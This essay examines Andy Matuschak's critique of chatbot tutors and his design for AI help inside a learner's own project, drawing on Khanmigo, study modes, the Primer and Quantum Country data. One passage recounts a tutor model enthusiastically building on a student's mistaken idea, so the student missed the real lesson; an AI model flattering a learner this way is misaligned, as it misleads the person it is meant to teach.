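# Andy Matuschak on AI tutors: augmenting or replacing human understanding

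## Matuschak's view of learning and his first response to GPT-4

Andy Matuschak is an independent researcher who designs software to help people think and learn. Since 2023 he has written a good deal about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and how they should help people who want to understand something. He thinks the models answer questions very well, but he rejects the popular goal of a chatbot tutor, a language model that teaches through a text conversation, usually towards objectives that someone other than the learner has chosen. He would rather build an augmented learning system, which is software that supports learning inside a project the learner already cares about, across applications and over time. Most of his reasons predate the models and come from a long-running dispute about how people learn and from his earlier jobs.

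### From Apple to patrons

Matuschak writes on his homepage that he helped build iOS, the iPhone's operating system, at Apple and then led research and development at Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises. The daily work at Apple suited him, but at the end of each year, he wrote in *In praise of the particular, and other lessons from 2023* (2024), he saw that somebody else could have done his projects and the difference would not have mattered. He told Joe Walker in the interview *Intellectual Exoskeletons* that after reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which David Deutsch argues that every problem has a solution unless the laws of physics forbid one, he sat on the company bus wondering what he was doing there. He now considers that reaction unhealthy, though it motivated him.

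At Khan Academy, Matuschak and the head of design, May-Li Khoe, noticed that colleagues often talked about making students learn things. When someone proposed an exercise to "make the students understand" some law, the two would restate the plan with the students as the subject, saying that the exercise would make it possible for students to notice a relationship. Matuschak told Walker that this habit changed how people spoke and, in his own impression, how they thought. The episode shows that he disliked an "authoritarian" stance towards learners well before anyone could build a capable chatbot tutor.

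He left the education field partly over the same issue. In a 2023 interview, *Andy Matuschak — The reason most learning tools fail*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that for the median student, the school system mostly pursues goals that are not the student's own. He was glad that others worked on that problem, but he chose to design for people who already want to learn something. His arguments therefore apply less widely, because he can assume a motivated adult and skip the work of motivating students, which takes up most of a teacher's day.

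Since then, members of the public have supported his research with small monthly payments through the membership site Patreon. His income is somewhere between a postdoctoral researcher's and a junior professor's, and he estimates that all his patrons, past and present, would fit in a Broadway theatre. Patrons get a letter about work in progress roughly once a month. He writes most of these letters for patrons first, then releases some to everyone and keeps others private, so the public record of his thinking is partial. It is also informal, because he tends to write his patrons a letter about a finding and move on, where an academic would write a paper. He told Patel he does this because he thinks the effort of promoting a result makes it harder to be honest about it.

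### Immersion and guided learning

Matuschak opened *How Might We Learn?*, a talk he gave in May 2024, with what people tell him about the most rewarding periods of growth in their lives. They tend to describe a start-up, a research project or an artistic urge. Learning was not their goal, but they learned a great deal and retained it for years. These are memories of success, and people who tried something similar and failed have less to tell. Matuschak recognizes this, and says that most attempts to "just dive in" end with people getting stuck or copying others without understanding them.

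Educators and psychologists have argued about such cases for generations. Advocates of immersion want people to learn by doing something they care about, where learning is not itself the aim. They stress motivation, discovery, and membership of a community of practice, a group of people who already do what a newcomer wants to learn and among whom the newcomer can start to take part. Advocates of guided learning, many of them cognitive psychologists, stress explanation, planned practice, and support that respects the limits of memory and attention. Matuschak holds that each side is right about what it stresses and wrong to dismiss the other. He thinks immersion makes learning meaningful but often ignores the mental constraints that determine whether people absorb anything. Guided learning sometimes does help them absorb the material, but usually loses the purpose that made them want to learn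 it.

He will not settle for half because of how he defines understanding. Adapting the philosopher John Dewey, he told Walker that people understand something when they can apply what they know flexibly and fluidly in a variety of contexts. By that standard, a course fails if its students pass the exam but cannot use the material a month later, and a project fails if the learner finished it by copying.

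The case for guidance is the better documented half. Matuschak (2024) sets it out in *Exorcising us of the Primer*, an essay mostly about the interactive book that educates a girl in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. Many technologists take from the novel the idea that people could learn almost everything by exploring a well-made environment. Matuschak disagrees, citing a 2006 critique by Kirschner and colleagues and a 2013 review by Lee and Anderson, and gives his own summary of the main problems. The first is that working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, is small. If solving a problem uses all of it, the student has no capacity left to learn from the solution, and can reach the right answer without learning anything reusable. The second problem is forgetting. New knowledge in an unfamiliar subject fades fast unless the learner has to recall it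 again later, and fluent use takes practice that exploration may never provide. The last problem is abstraction. Concrete activity builds intuition, but students who meet an idea in only one concrete case often fail to recognise it in another, and it is hard to see how they would discover formal notation by themselves.

Matuschak acknowledges that people remember an insight better when they have produced it themselves, and that finding it can be thrilling. The critique weakens the claim that exploration is enough. It doesn't apply to lessons that begin with a hands-on puzzle and follow it with an explanation, which Matuschak likes. His summary is only a few paragraphs long and gives no effect sizes, so it shows that unguided discovery has known weaknesses but not how much guidance a given learner needs.

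Part of the answer is scaffolding, temporary help that lets learners do what they could not yet do alone. In the interview with Patel, he gave examples such as an easier version of the question, a half-finished solution, and a worked example in which the student predicts the next step. The teacher removes this help as the learner improves, which researchers call fading, because help that stays too long hinders learning. A student who has solved plenty of calculus problems learns less from filling in one blank than from solving a whole problem.

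A syllabus is scaffolding too, because it supports metacognition, the planning, monitoring and judging of one's own thinking. The harder people concentrate on what they are reading, the less attention they have for deciding what to read next or noticing that they have stopped following. So in an unfamiliar field, Matuschak borrows the syllabus of a graduate course to do part of the planning. In computer science, which he knows well, he mostly does without one. He also warns that readers who trust the plan and work through every chapter tend to get bored and quit, and would do better to skip around according to their interests.

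In 2023, Matuschak's own observations made the metacognitive problem look worse than he had thought. That year he stopped running large experiments and instead sat for hours beside individual students while they used prototypes he had made for them. His work with one student suggested to him that people sometimes seem to have forgotten something they never understood, and that they cannot reliably tell the difference. He calls this a hypothesis, and it needs more evidence because it began with a single student. If it is right, it counts against both immersion without help and any tool that only drills memory.

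Matuschak has less evidence for the other half of his view, the power of meaning, than for the limits of the mind, where he can point to experiments. He relies mainly on recollections, including his own, and on examples such as hobbyists who comb through old almanacs to master an obscure eighteenth-century knot. His own views and habits don't settle the question either. He told Patel that he feels drawn both to the most regimented traditions in educational psychology and to those closest to unschooling, in which children direct their own learning, and that he could not fully put the combination into words. He also has a service called Beeminder charge him money if he skips his daily memory practice, even though he chose the practice freely and it is central to his research.

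### Why compromise fails, and when immersion needs no help

Schools already try to compromise with project-based learning, in which a teacher arranges a sequence of projects to give students some of the motivation of real work and some of the structure of a course. Matuschak thinks it often delivers neither. At university he wanted to program 3D games, so he took a project-based course in computer graphics. But the projects weren't his own, and a few weeks in he was writing code to render bumpy surfaces more efficiently. Because the course was built strictly around projects, it had no long textbook readings or problem sets, and he was just translating mathematics he had been given into code. He ended up with "a project I didn't care about, implementing math I didn't understand."

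A defender of project-based learning could fairly answer that this course was badly designed and that one anecdote cannot refute the whole approach. But the anecdote does show two separate faults. Letting the students pick their own projects would have motivated them but left the mathematics as opaque as before, while adding a textbook would have explained the mathematics without motivating them. Matuschak concludes that a designer has to provide fully for both motivation and understanding, by making the learner's real project the main activity and bringing in explanation, practice and memory support where needed.

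"Wherever they are needed" has a fairly exact meaning in the talk. Immersion works unaided when the material is simple enough to process on the fly, given what the learner already knows, and when ordinary participation keeps reinforcing everything important, so that the learner becomes fluent without arranging any practice.

Examples Matuschak had given Patel a year earlier show how each condition can fail. Two of them concern the first condition. Someone who tries to learn Swahili by immersion at a Swahili community centre cannot get started, because they don't understand anything said there. Church pianists become superb sight-readers by playing new hymns every Sunday, but nobody gets the post without already playing decently. The second condition can fail with a rare disease. A fully competent doctor may see a certain set of symptoms only once every couple of years, too seldom for the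 work itself to keep the diagnosis in memory. Matuschak suspects that creative insight is often similar, since it depends on remembering some odd fact at the one moment when it becomes useful.

He says the two conditions fail "most of the time". He gives no count, and how often they fail would surely differ between, say, cooking and quantum physics. But the conditions turn a dispute between schools of thought into something a designer can check for a particular person and task. They also explain why he was stuck for years. The right support depends on what the learner knows and what the project demands at the time, and no textbook author can know either in advance.

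### The first response to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. Matuschak had a growing number of design ideas, but he first considered whether he should pursue them at all.

Matuschak's working notes from that month are a rough list, and he says in them that he does not yet know what he thinks. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), he sorts the harms that people attribute to AI and sets aside some that he tentatively thinks society can absorb. These include students cheating in school ("School needs to be remade anyway"), people forming unhealthy relationships with AIs, unequal access, and biased models. He says some of these would concern him a good deal if he were an AI researcher, but his main fear is the pace of AI development. He describes himself as normally an accelerationist about technology who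 wants genome editing and brain implants to arrive sooner. He also wants AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, but "more slowly, or maybe more carefully".

Matuschak developed the notes into an essay, *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), which he released to patrons in April and to the public in May. He wrote that GPT-4 had shocked him because it could outperform a well-educated teenager at many short mental tasks. He feared mass unemployment, cyberattacks, the entrenchment of power, accidents with systems nobody understands, and a superintelligence with the wrong aims. He was imagining software that would run on such models, including a new interface for reading, and he wanted to know whether that made him complicit even though he was not training the models himself.

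An acquaintance told Matuschak, a little sheepishly, that he was not important enough for it to matter. He accepts this about his direct effect but is more troubled by his indirect effect. Young designers follow his example, start-ups copy his prototypes, and investors follow the start-ups. He can't disown the copying, since he relies on others to turn his research into products. He then asks what would happen if everyone assumed that a useful AI tool in a harmless-looking field must be fine, and concludes that jobs might disappear at a startling rate. The opposite rule, never to displace a job, would have prohibited the steam engine. Any sensible rule in between has to weigh how fast jobs disappear against how fast people can retrain and how strong the safety net is, and he admits that nobody can work that out beforehand.

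So he adopts personal limits in place of a principle:

- He will not publish or deploy an AI system unless he expects it to bring significant social benefit.
- He will not uncritically promote other people's AI systems on social networks.
- He will not work on AI that is likely to displace jobs directly, that someone could turn straight into a weapon, or that could cause a disastrous accident.
- He will keep a public list of personal stories about AI's effects, and will try out some way for the public to take part in deciding whether he releases his first AI project.

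Because of the limit on jobs, he would not work on self-driving cars for the time being, though he acknowledges how many people die in road accidents. The first limit is much less strict, because he alone judges what counts as significant benefit, and he reports still feeling a "nagging hint of motivated reasoning". He tentatively approves the reading interface as "OK for now, with numerous caveats". He refuses to work on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes the models themselves more powerful. He does not think safety research fully avoids this problem either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to align models with human preferences and also made them far more capable.

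In the essay, Matuschak says almost nothing about how AI might affect learners. He treats reading software as innocuous and sees the danger in the labour market and the race between laboratories. A year later, the question of learning was still open for him. In *What's worth learning if we have AGI?* (March 2024), he admitted that he had not absorbed GPT-4's arrival and kept stumbling over plans he had made before such models existed.

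In a May 2024 talk, Matuschak said that nearly every mention of AI in learning technology still made him roll his eyes, but that AI had finally given him what felt like "some traction" on combining immersion with guidance. In 2023 he had called the language model an implementation detail of a reading interface. Now he presented a design concept in which an AI could see the learner's actual project, which a textbook author cannot, and fit its help to it. He also raised a moral worry specific to learning, that people would use AI to impose their own agenda on learners by finding and correcting what each child gets wrong. This is the old Khan Academy complaint applied to a far more powerful tool. In a working note last updated in November 2025, he took up a separate worry about what people may lose by handing their knowledge over to machines.

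Matuschak had not changed his mind about frontier models, the most powerful at a given time. He told the same audience that he feared despots locking in their power, easier access to bioweapons and economic chaos, and that he would not feel comfortable researching more powerful models. But he kept building with the models other people made. In *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT in March 2026, he demonstrated extensions to his own writing software. Coding agents, AI systems that write programs, had produced the extensions without his supervising the code.

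## What chatbot tutors do well and what they lack

In his May 2024 talk, Matuschak gave "two cheers for chatbot tutors". He said language models are great at answering the long tail of questions that are too specific for any textbook or help page to cover. On routine tasks, they can often work out what has gone wrong and help the learner continue. He added that they give good answers only if the learner asks the question clearly enough.

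That condition has mattered a great deal in practice. The best-known chatbot tutor is Khanmigo, which Khan Academy, Matuschak's former employer, built on GPT-4 and launched in March 2023. Sal Khan, its founder, said in a TED talk that year that AI would give every student on the planet an "amazing personal tutor". Three years later he conceded that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event", according to *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a story by the education news site Chalkbeat that WSB-TV reprinted. One reason, said Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, is that the AI can respond only to what students ask, and "students aren't great at asking questions well". A geometry teacher in Indiana saw the same problem in her classroom and stopped using the tool. Her superintendent thinks students have become much better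 at asking, so some of the trouble may pass with practice. But practice won't help novices who haven't noticed that they are confused, because they have no question to type.

### A hired tutor as the standard

Matuschak compared chatbot tutors with human experts, who are surprisingly affordable to hire as tutors in technical subjects because postdocs and graduate students earn so little. He had told Patel in 2023 that many would gladly take $60 an hour. In his example, an adult hires a tutor in signal processing, the mathematics of extracting information from measurements, because he wants to help create brain-computer interfaces. The learner would tell the tutor about this goal and expect every conversation to serve it. A typical chatbot tutor instead follows its makers' list of things he ought to know, and Matuschak said it treats him as defective until he says the right ones.

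He would also ask the tutor to sit beside him while he tried to do something real with the material. The tutor could see what he was pointing at and occasionally take over the keyboard for a minute. He compared the chatbot tutor that people were describing in 2024 to someone in "a windowless box" who sees only what is passed under the door on scraps of paper. Learners had to leave their work to consult the chatbot.

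Over weeks, a human tutor gets to know a student's interests, strengths and confusions, while the chatbot tutors of the time forgot them. Matuschak thought longer context windows, which let a model take more text into account at once, could fix this. He cared at least as much that talking to a tutor who works in the field is already a small way of taking part in it. Transactional sessions with software feel like "learning time", separate from the field itself.

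The last example is Aristotle, whom enthusiasts like to mention because he tutored Alexander the Great. Matuschak thinks Aristotle's value lay in showing a pupil how an earnest, intellectually engaged adult thinks about problems, and why. He doubts that it lay in diagnosing misconceptions. A pupil picks up the tutor's taste in a discipline and may come to see himself differently.

The evidence for this is thin, as Matuschak partly admits. He told Patel that in studies of tutoring, even tutors who don't know much have a very large effect, and that experts do better still. He is a little sceptical of these studies, since no test would show that a student had absorbed a worldview. That is a fair complaint, but it means no measurements support his claim about Aristotle. The studies may also count against chatbots, because if "another warm body" accounts for much of the benefit, a chatbot lacks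 something that neither expertise nor memory would supply.

The comparison also depends on the learner being an adult with a purpose and $60 to spend. Most of the students Khan had in mind would otherwise have no tutor, and for them a mediocre tutor may be much better than none. Even a perfect tutor would not satisfy Matuschak, who would ideally join the new discipline and learn what he needed from its practitioners.

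### What current products can do

The complaints that AI tutors forget and can't see were about the products of 2024, and the companies have since fixed much of both problems. In *AI Tutors*, a printed debate from early 2025, Bailey defended Khan's vision against Warner and predicted that AI tutors would soon be able to read a student's earlier work, see, and listen.

ChatGPT is no longer "amnesic". It can now draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It does not keep every detail, and users can inspect and correct a summary of what it remembers. For a tutor, though, the most useful thing to remember is exactly what the student has not understood, and a general store of preferences and past topics may not include that. Khan Academy has gone further by giving Khanmigo data on each student's mastery of a skill and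 its prerequisites, according to its *Learning in the Open*. It can do this because it has a fixed curriculum to measure students against, which is the feature Matuschak likes least.

Chatbots are no longer confined to a windowless box either, since some can now see a user's screen. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how ChatGPT reads the screen, clicks and types in the apps and websites that the user allows, and how a Mac user can attach the front window to a chat with one keystroke. An optional feature called Computer History logs a user's interactions with chosen apps and sites so that ChatGPT can refer back to earlier work (OpenAI, 2026, release note of 13 August). It takes no screenshots and covers only what it has captured since the user switched it on. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude can also look at the screen and operate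 desktop programs, asking permission for each one, but the feature is still in beta and complex tasks sometimes need a second attempt. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* describes how people can share a screen or camera view during a spoken conversation with Google's assistant.

The software can now join learners where they are working, but the companies mostly advertise it as a way to delegate tasks. OpenAI's examples include finding the over-budget categories in a spreadsheet and filling out a form, and Anthropic points out that Claude can keep working while the user steps away. Matuschak's tutor, by contrast, takes the keyboard briefly, in front of the student, and hands it back. A learner could ask the software for that kind of help.

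Chatbots offer separate modes for teaching. OpenAI's study mode, released in July 2025, is meant to give "step by step guidance instead of quick answers" (*Introducing study mode*). It may ask what the student already knows, where they got stuck or what step they would try next. Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* describes a similar mode called Guided Learning, along with diagrams, videos, quizzes and, for adults in the United States, answers drawn from OpenStax textbooks.

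These modes partly serve the learner's purpose. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* advises users to say what they are trying to do, but its examples are all student tasks: solving a problem, studying for a test and understanding a reading. Study mode is also missing from Projects, which keeps ChatGPT conversations about one piece of work together. That looks like an accident of how the features were packaged, since anyone can ask ordinary ChatGPT to explain things inside a project. The omission is still odd, given Matuschak's argument that help with learning belongs inside the learner's own work.

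A developer who had spent months building a rival tutor found nearly the opposite fault. In Modern Descartes' *What ChatGPT Study Mode gets right and wrong* (2025), a launch-day blog post, he worried that this style of teaching lets the student run the lesson. In sessions with his own tutor, he had sometimes seized on what he took for a key idea, and the model's enthusiastic replies had built on it. He later realised that the idea was not central and that he had missed the actual lesson. Planning the lesson beforehand did not solve this, because someone with expertise and taste has to judge whether the plan is good.

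Matuschak's description of software with a list of things the learner should know fits Khanmigo much better than a general chatbot, which has no list unless somebody supplies one. Without a list, the learner can stray from the material without anyone noticing. A good human tutor knows what the student needs to learn and lets the student choose the direction, but neither kind of product yet does both reliably.

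A model may well be able to demonstrate how an expert would attack a problem, which is part of what Matuschak wants from Aristotle. But the learner hopes to join the people who work in the field, and features such as a better memory or a view of the screen will not make the chatbot one of them.

### Defective children and bicycles

At the end of the talk, Matuschak said that his main moral concern within learning was a "condescending, authoritarian" way of thinking about it. In what he called a caricature, enthusiasts look at "all these defective kids" who lack the required knowledge, and promise that AI will find where each one is wrong or ignorant and correct it. This is called personalized learning. He traces the attitude to people thinking about educating, which they want to do to others, when they should think about learning, which they want for themselves. *Why Sal Khan’t* (Mishra,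 2026) makes a similar charge against Khan, that he learns by making things but teaches by telling.

The methods in the caricature are real. Warner, the sceptic in the 2025 debate, describes the usual model of personalized learning. Somebody decides what students need to know and maps it. The software tests each student to find their place on the map, gives them suitable material, makes them use it, measures the result and moves them along. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan praises his platform for giving teachers "a data-driven map of who has mastered a concept and who is stuck".

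The contempt is harder to find. Khan writes about students who lack money and support, and says that the new version of Khanmigo still lets them choose whether to engage. A few paragraphs later he says that his team had to make productive struggle "harder to sidestep". Both can be true of the same product, but they are in tension, and a student who would rather do something else will mostly notice that the struggle is harder to avoid. According to OpenAI, parents can schedule hours in which a teenager's new chats start in study mode, and administrators of some school and university accounts can require the mode, so that students can't turn it off.

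Matuschak prefers the metaphor of a "bicycle for the mind", Steve Jobs's phrase for the computer. A bicycle serves only its rider's purposes, lets them reach more places, and is fun to ride, especially with friends. But the metaphor does not fully satisfy him, because it assumes the destination is already known. The periods of growth that people treasure often centre on creative projects, in which they are trying to get somewhere nobody has been, so a faster way to reach known places is not enough.

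The developer's wasted sessions show another weakness in the metaphor, which is that a bicycle doesn't help a rider who is lost. Matuschak knows that novices need a guide, which is why he borrows graduate syllabuses. So he must accept some expert direction, but he objects when someone else decides what it is for.

### Nell never sets a problem

Two months after the talk, Matuschak developed the objection in his essay on the Primer, the interactive book in *The Diamond Age*. He had wanted to build it for years, and he still wants much of what it offers. When Nell, its young reader, fails to light a fire from wet logs, the book responds to her frustration with a hint, making a stray spark land in dry grass. After more failures, it gives her another by making a gust of wind blow leaves towards her. Matuschak admires how the book offers and withdraws support so that her struggles never end in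 failure.

Matuschak's case against the Primer starts from its purpose. In the novel, a patron called Finkle-McGraw complains that schools turn out dull, uniform children. He commissions the Primer from an engineer and sends him home to ponder the word "subversive", as Matuschak noted in *The Primer’s goal is to produce creative, subversive youth*. The book is supposed to produce independent minds, but nobody tells Nell this or anything else about what its makers want for her. They chose the topics of its twelve imaginary lands without reference to her, and her own curiosities are treated as side quests.

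Its makers also choose the problems. Nell solves puzzle after puzzle, each with a set solution, and collects keys while she waits for her real life to begin. Readers never see her start a substantial project on her own initiative. She also works alone. The characters in the book exist only to manipulate her or be manipulated by her, and the actress who voices them reads from a script and cannot see Nell's responses.

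Matuschak concludes that someone who has spent their whole life on well-defined problems is "unlikely to suddenly pose interesting problems or find startling solutions". In an earlier note, *The Primer isn’t a viable enabling environment*, he put it more sharply, writing that the Primer teaches Nell to delegate her curiosity. He also called the book one long "onboarding" for the rest of her life. In April 2024, in *“Primer” is an unsituated framing*, he objected to the word "primer" because it suggests a shallow children's pool where people must learn the basics before they may take part.

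Matuschak's argument depends on the inference that a student who is always given problems cannot pose them, and he gives no evidence for it. He writes that he simply doesn't believe such an education can work. His wider view of learning gives the inference some support. If people become fluent only in what they practise, and skills transfer poorly from one situation to another, then years of solving puzzles should make Nell good at solving puzzles but not at choosing which questions are worth asking, a different skill that she never practises.

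Most working scientists, however, spent fifteen years or more on problems that teachers had set, and then learned to find their own during a doctorate. The set problems probably helped them, because seeing what a field is missing takes a good deal of knowledge. But they also had a later stage, which Nell lacks, in which an experienced researcher expected them to come up with a question. So the argument counts against an education that never includes such a stage. It does not show that set problems do harm, let alone that an hour a day with a chatbot tutor does.

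Matuschak's own counterexample supports the same point. Y Combinator, a programme for new technology companies, surrounds founders with talks, dinners, office hours and deadlines designed to instil a particular set of ideas and values. Matuschak admires the programme despite its clear agenda, because its structure serves a company that matters enormously to the founders. He wants to invert the Primer in a similar way, so that learners are ultimately responsible for their own agenda and the system offers guidance and support.

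### The case for a set curriculum

Many children, unlike the founders who arrive at Y Combinator, haven't yet found what they would want to build. Matuschak asked Patel to imagine a child who would love ocean geology but is growing up in a landlocked country where nobody talks about it. Left to follow their existing interests, the child would never discover the subject. If the school brings in a guest speaker, one lecture may inspire the child, and Matuschak counts that as good even though the child would not have chosen to attend. A tool that augments a learner's thinking doesn't solve this either, because learners can't ask for a subject they don't know exists.

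In the same interview he brought up John Dewey's argument that letting younger children follow every whim leaves them ruled by passing impulses, and so not really free. Matuschak found this compelling but added that it "doesn't authorize tyranny". Asked what he would do with a twelve-year-old, he said he would expose the child to many topics, talk frankly about where each choice might lead and coerce as little as possible. He said he felt very confused about it. He also said that any child of his would have second chances, and could sort out a bad choice at twenty-four or thirty-two.

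Many of the students Khan has in mind would not have those chances. He argues that families with time and money will always find elite tutoring for their children, and that schools that ban AI deny everyone else tools that could narrow the gap. Unlike free choice, a common curriculum protects these students by keeping later options open that their parents could not pay to reopen. It also lets teachers see who has fallen behind.

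Bailey adds that in American schools, a set curriculum would seldom replace a child's own project. Just over a third of teachers use at least one English curriculum that matches the official standards, and many look for lesson ideas on sites such as Pinterest, where the quality is often low. Bailey thinks AI would be worthwhile even if it only helped schools teach from coherent, well-made materials.

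A learner's own goals are also harder to separate from other people's than Matuschak's contrast suggests. The developer at Modern Descartes thinks that very few students learn for the sake of learning, and that most want a diploma, a licence or a test score and learn what they must to get it. Medical school applicants don't choose the syllabus for the entrance exam, but they do want to pass it, and a tutor that drills the syllabus helps them do so.

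Motivation is a problem for the case for the curriculum. Students mostly didn't use Khanmigo, and Chalkbeat has since reported on a study in which middle school students rarely used it when they had the option. Khan compares the first version to a helper who sits at the back of the classroom waiting for students to come over, which few do. Meyer's *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* is an obituary for the whole idea of software that tutors as well as people do. Warner cites a Gallup survey in which 60 per cent of students said that wanting to know more about a topic had got them excited about learning, while 23 per cent said the same of technology in the lesson.

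These figures may lend some support to Matuschak's view, since they suggest that students won't use a tutor unless they share its purpose. But they don't show that the same students would have used a tool with no agenda, because students who don't ask a chatbot for help with algebra may not ask it for help with anything.

He has tried to design for such students. At Khan Academy, his team often had in mind a learner at about the 25th percentile, and looked for activities that would raise questions a child wanted to answer. One model was Cuisenaire rods, coloured sticks in ten lengths. A child who lays two four-unit rods end to end beside the eight-unit rod finds that they match it exactly, and that no two rods of the same colour match the seven-unit rod. The child's curiosity is real even though an adult chose the topic. The team wanted something equally inviting for advanced mathematics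 and for debates in history.

Matuschak has since left most of this work to others and designs for adults who already have a purpose. He is not entirely comfortable with that decision, since he suspects that much future invention will come from students who now rank near the 20th percentile because school bores them. He told Patel that he doesn't quite know how to contend with that.

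## A design for AI help inside the learner's own project

In his May 2024 talk, Matuschak presented his alternative to the chatbot tutor through a story about Sam, an invented character who uses imagined software. Sam studied computer science and works as a software engineer at a large technology company. Sam has grown bored with the job but is fascinated by brain-computer interfaces, devices that read brain signals so that a person can, for example, move a cursor without using their hands. Whenever a new result appears, Sam opens the paper, looks for a way to contribute and gets stuck on all the unfamiliar topics.

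### Sam's project

Sam asks the AI for help getting started. The AI runs on Sam's computer and, with Sam's permission, can use old university coursework, current work projects and browsing history to judge what Sam could do. Sam likes the idea of reproducing the data analysis in one of the papers. Its authors wrote their own Python package for the analysis but never published the code. Sam has built open-source tools before, so writing a public version would be a real contribution that relies largely on skills Sam already has.

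The package is a signal processing pipeline, a series of steps that turns raw recordings into something researchers can interpret. Sam finds a public dataset and starts work. This AI can read the paper and work across several applications, while an ordinary coding assistant would see only the code. The AI proposes a changeset, a list of exact edits that Sam can inspect in the code editor. Then Sam asks what the setting "axis=1" means. In Python's numerical libraries, it usually tells a function to work along the second dimension of a table of numbers. Sam needs the dataset's documentation to know whether that dimension holds, say, moments in time or electrodes. The AI underlines the part of its answer that depends on the dataset, and clicking it opens the documentation at the relevant line.

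The next step is downsampling, which means keeping fewer measurements per second. The AI builds a live figure to explain it. Matuschak calls such explanations dynamic media because they respond to the user. Sam tries different sampling rates, watches the signal change and notices that some of its peaks have vanished. The figure uses the same data and code libraries as Sam's project, so Sam can open its source code, tinker with it and copy parts of it into the project.

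Short explanations stop being enough when Sam reaches band-pass filters, which keep the frequencies within a chosen range and remove the rest. Sam can paste in code for a filter but has no idea what it does. To understand it, Sam needs to learn about the frequency domain, which describes a signal by how much of each frequency it contains instead of by its value at each moment. Sam also needs to learn about the Nyquist rate, which is twice the highest frequency in the signal. Sam has to take measurements faster than that to capture the signal fully.

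So the AI suggests a thousand-page undergraduate textbook and marks several routes in its table of contents. A 25-page route explains what the filters do and why. A deeper one covers the mathematics of how they work, and an even deeper one would let Sam implement them. Notes throughout the text connect it to Sam's project. The AI also inserts questions to make Sam think harder about the material and picks out the exercises most worth doing.

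Afterwards, Sam's highlights and questions become material for practice. A widget on the home screen shows short questions that Sam can answer on the bus. Their wording varies, and they get harder as Sam gains confidence. Longer tasks open in Sam's Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results. The AI also suggests a local neurotechnology meetup, where Sam meets a scientist and arranges to talk over coffee. Sam records that conversation with permission, and the AI turns a surprising moment from it into a question for later reflection.

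### Four principles and a shared book

Matuschak draws four design principles from the story. Learners should get guidance within their real work, as when the AI explains a line of code using the paper and the dataset. When Sam has to leave the project to study, the studying should stay connected to it, which is why the notes in the textbook mention Sam's filters. The design should also make immersion easier, by finding a first project within reach and introducing Sam to people in the field. Finally, it should make study effective, through practice that recurs at the right times and deepens.

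Matuschak chose a standard textbook deliberately, because he thinks a field needs key texts that everyone can refer to as common ground. Some technologists would instead have AI write a book for each reader. Such a book might suit Sam better, but the scientist at the coffee meeting would never have read it. A widely used book has also had many readers to catch its mistakes. Matuschak would like the standard texts to be dynamic media. Until somebody writes those, he imagines AI generating live versions of the printed figures.

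Matuschak has since built a small part of this. In his March 2026 talk at MIT, he demonstrated a prototype reading environment in which independent plugins add layers to the same research paper. One colours sentences by whether they state a goal, a method or a result. Another tints each citation to show whether the reader already knows the work. Both re-create other researchers' systems, each of which had required readers to switch to a separate program. In the same talk, he complained that the industry had crammed machine intelligence into chat interfaces that had barely changed since his teens. The rest of Sam's system is still "a first sketch", as he called it in July 2024, and no learner has tried it.

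### Evidence from Quantum Country

The practice component is the exception, since Matuschak has years of data on an earlier version of it. It relies on a well-known property of memory. Recalling something soon after learning it strengthens the memory and slows forgetting, so the next occasion to recall it can come later, and the one after that later still. If the first occasion comes too late, people have to look up the answer, which strengthens the memory much less, and they may well have to look it up again. A memory system deliberately creates a sequence of successful recalls by asking questions at growing intervals.

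Quantum Country is a free online introduction to quantum computing that Matuschak wrote with the physicist Michael Nielsen. Its first chapter contains 112 questions, in small sets between passages. Readers think of each answer, check it and mark themselves right or wrong. They later get emails inviting them to review the questions. In the version that Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) describe, the first review comes after five days. Each successful review lengthens the interval, which reaches four months after five successes, and each mistake shortens it by one step.

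Most readers take about four hours to read the chapter. Matuschak reported that with about 90 minutes of additional practice, the median reader could correctly answer more than a hundred of the questions after over two months without practice. His plot also shows retention growing exponentially with each round of practice. But if the system tests a reader after five days, the reader can demonstrate at most five days of retention, so the curve partly reflects the testing schedule. Matuschak admits this in *Plots of demonstrated retention exaggerate exponential benefit of practice*. He thinks the true curve is probably exponential too but isn't sure. The criticism doesn't apply to the two-month figure, though that figure doesn't show how much readers would have remembered without the practice.

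Matuschak and Nielsen removed nine questions from the chapter for some readers and slipped them into a practice session a month later. Most of these readers missed the three hardest questions, about 30 per cent missed the middle three, and about 15 per cent missed the easiest three. A second group answered the questions while reading, and the next day retried any they had missed, then did not see them for a month. They did noticeably better, though many still missed some. A third group also practised once more a week after reading, which took less than a minute for all nine questions. A month after reading, at least 90 per cent of that group answered each question correctly.

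Practice made a larger difference to the quarter of readers who had missed the most questions on their first reading. Without practice, most of them missed about two thirds of the nine questions. With practice only around the time of reading, about half of them still missed about half the questions. After the extra round of practice, even these readers did quite well.

These groups were not the arms of a single randomised trial. In Matuschak's plan, *2020-01 Quantum Country efficacy experiment*, new readers either practised as usual or first saw the nine questions five days or a month after reading. No group practised only around the time of reading. He also planned to exclude readers from the practising group if they had reviewed the nine questions fewer than twice before the test. Because the other groups had no matching rule, this would remove less diligent readers only from the practising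 group.

Matuschak reported in *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal* that the median reader in the five-day group answered five of the nine questions correctly, while the median reader who had waited a month answered six. He concluded that the experiment had apparently measured no forgetting. Practising the chapter's other questions may have helped readers retain related knowledge. Or many readers may never have absorbed the answers, which is closer to what he suspected after sitting beside students in 2023. Practice clearly helped in either case, but it may have done so by teaching readers what they had missed on the page.

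An earlier experiment came closer to testing forgetting, because its participants had all answered the questions once already. Matuschak and Nielsen held back eight questions from 25 readers for two weeks, and the readers' accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent. Among 16 readers who kept reviewing, accuracy rose from 89 to 96 per cent. With so few people, the fall is within the margin of error.

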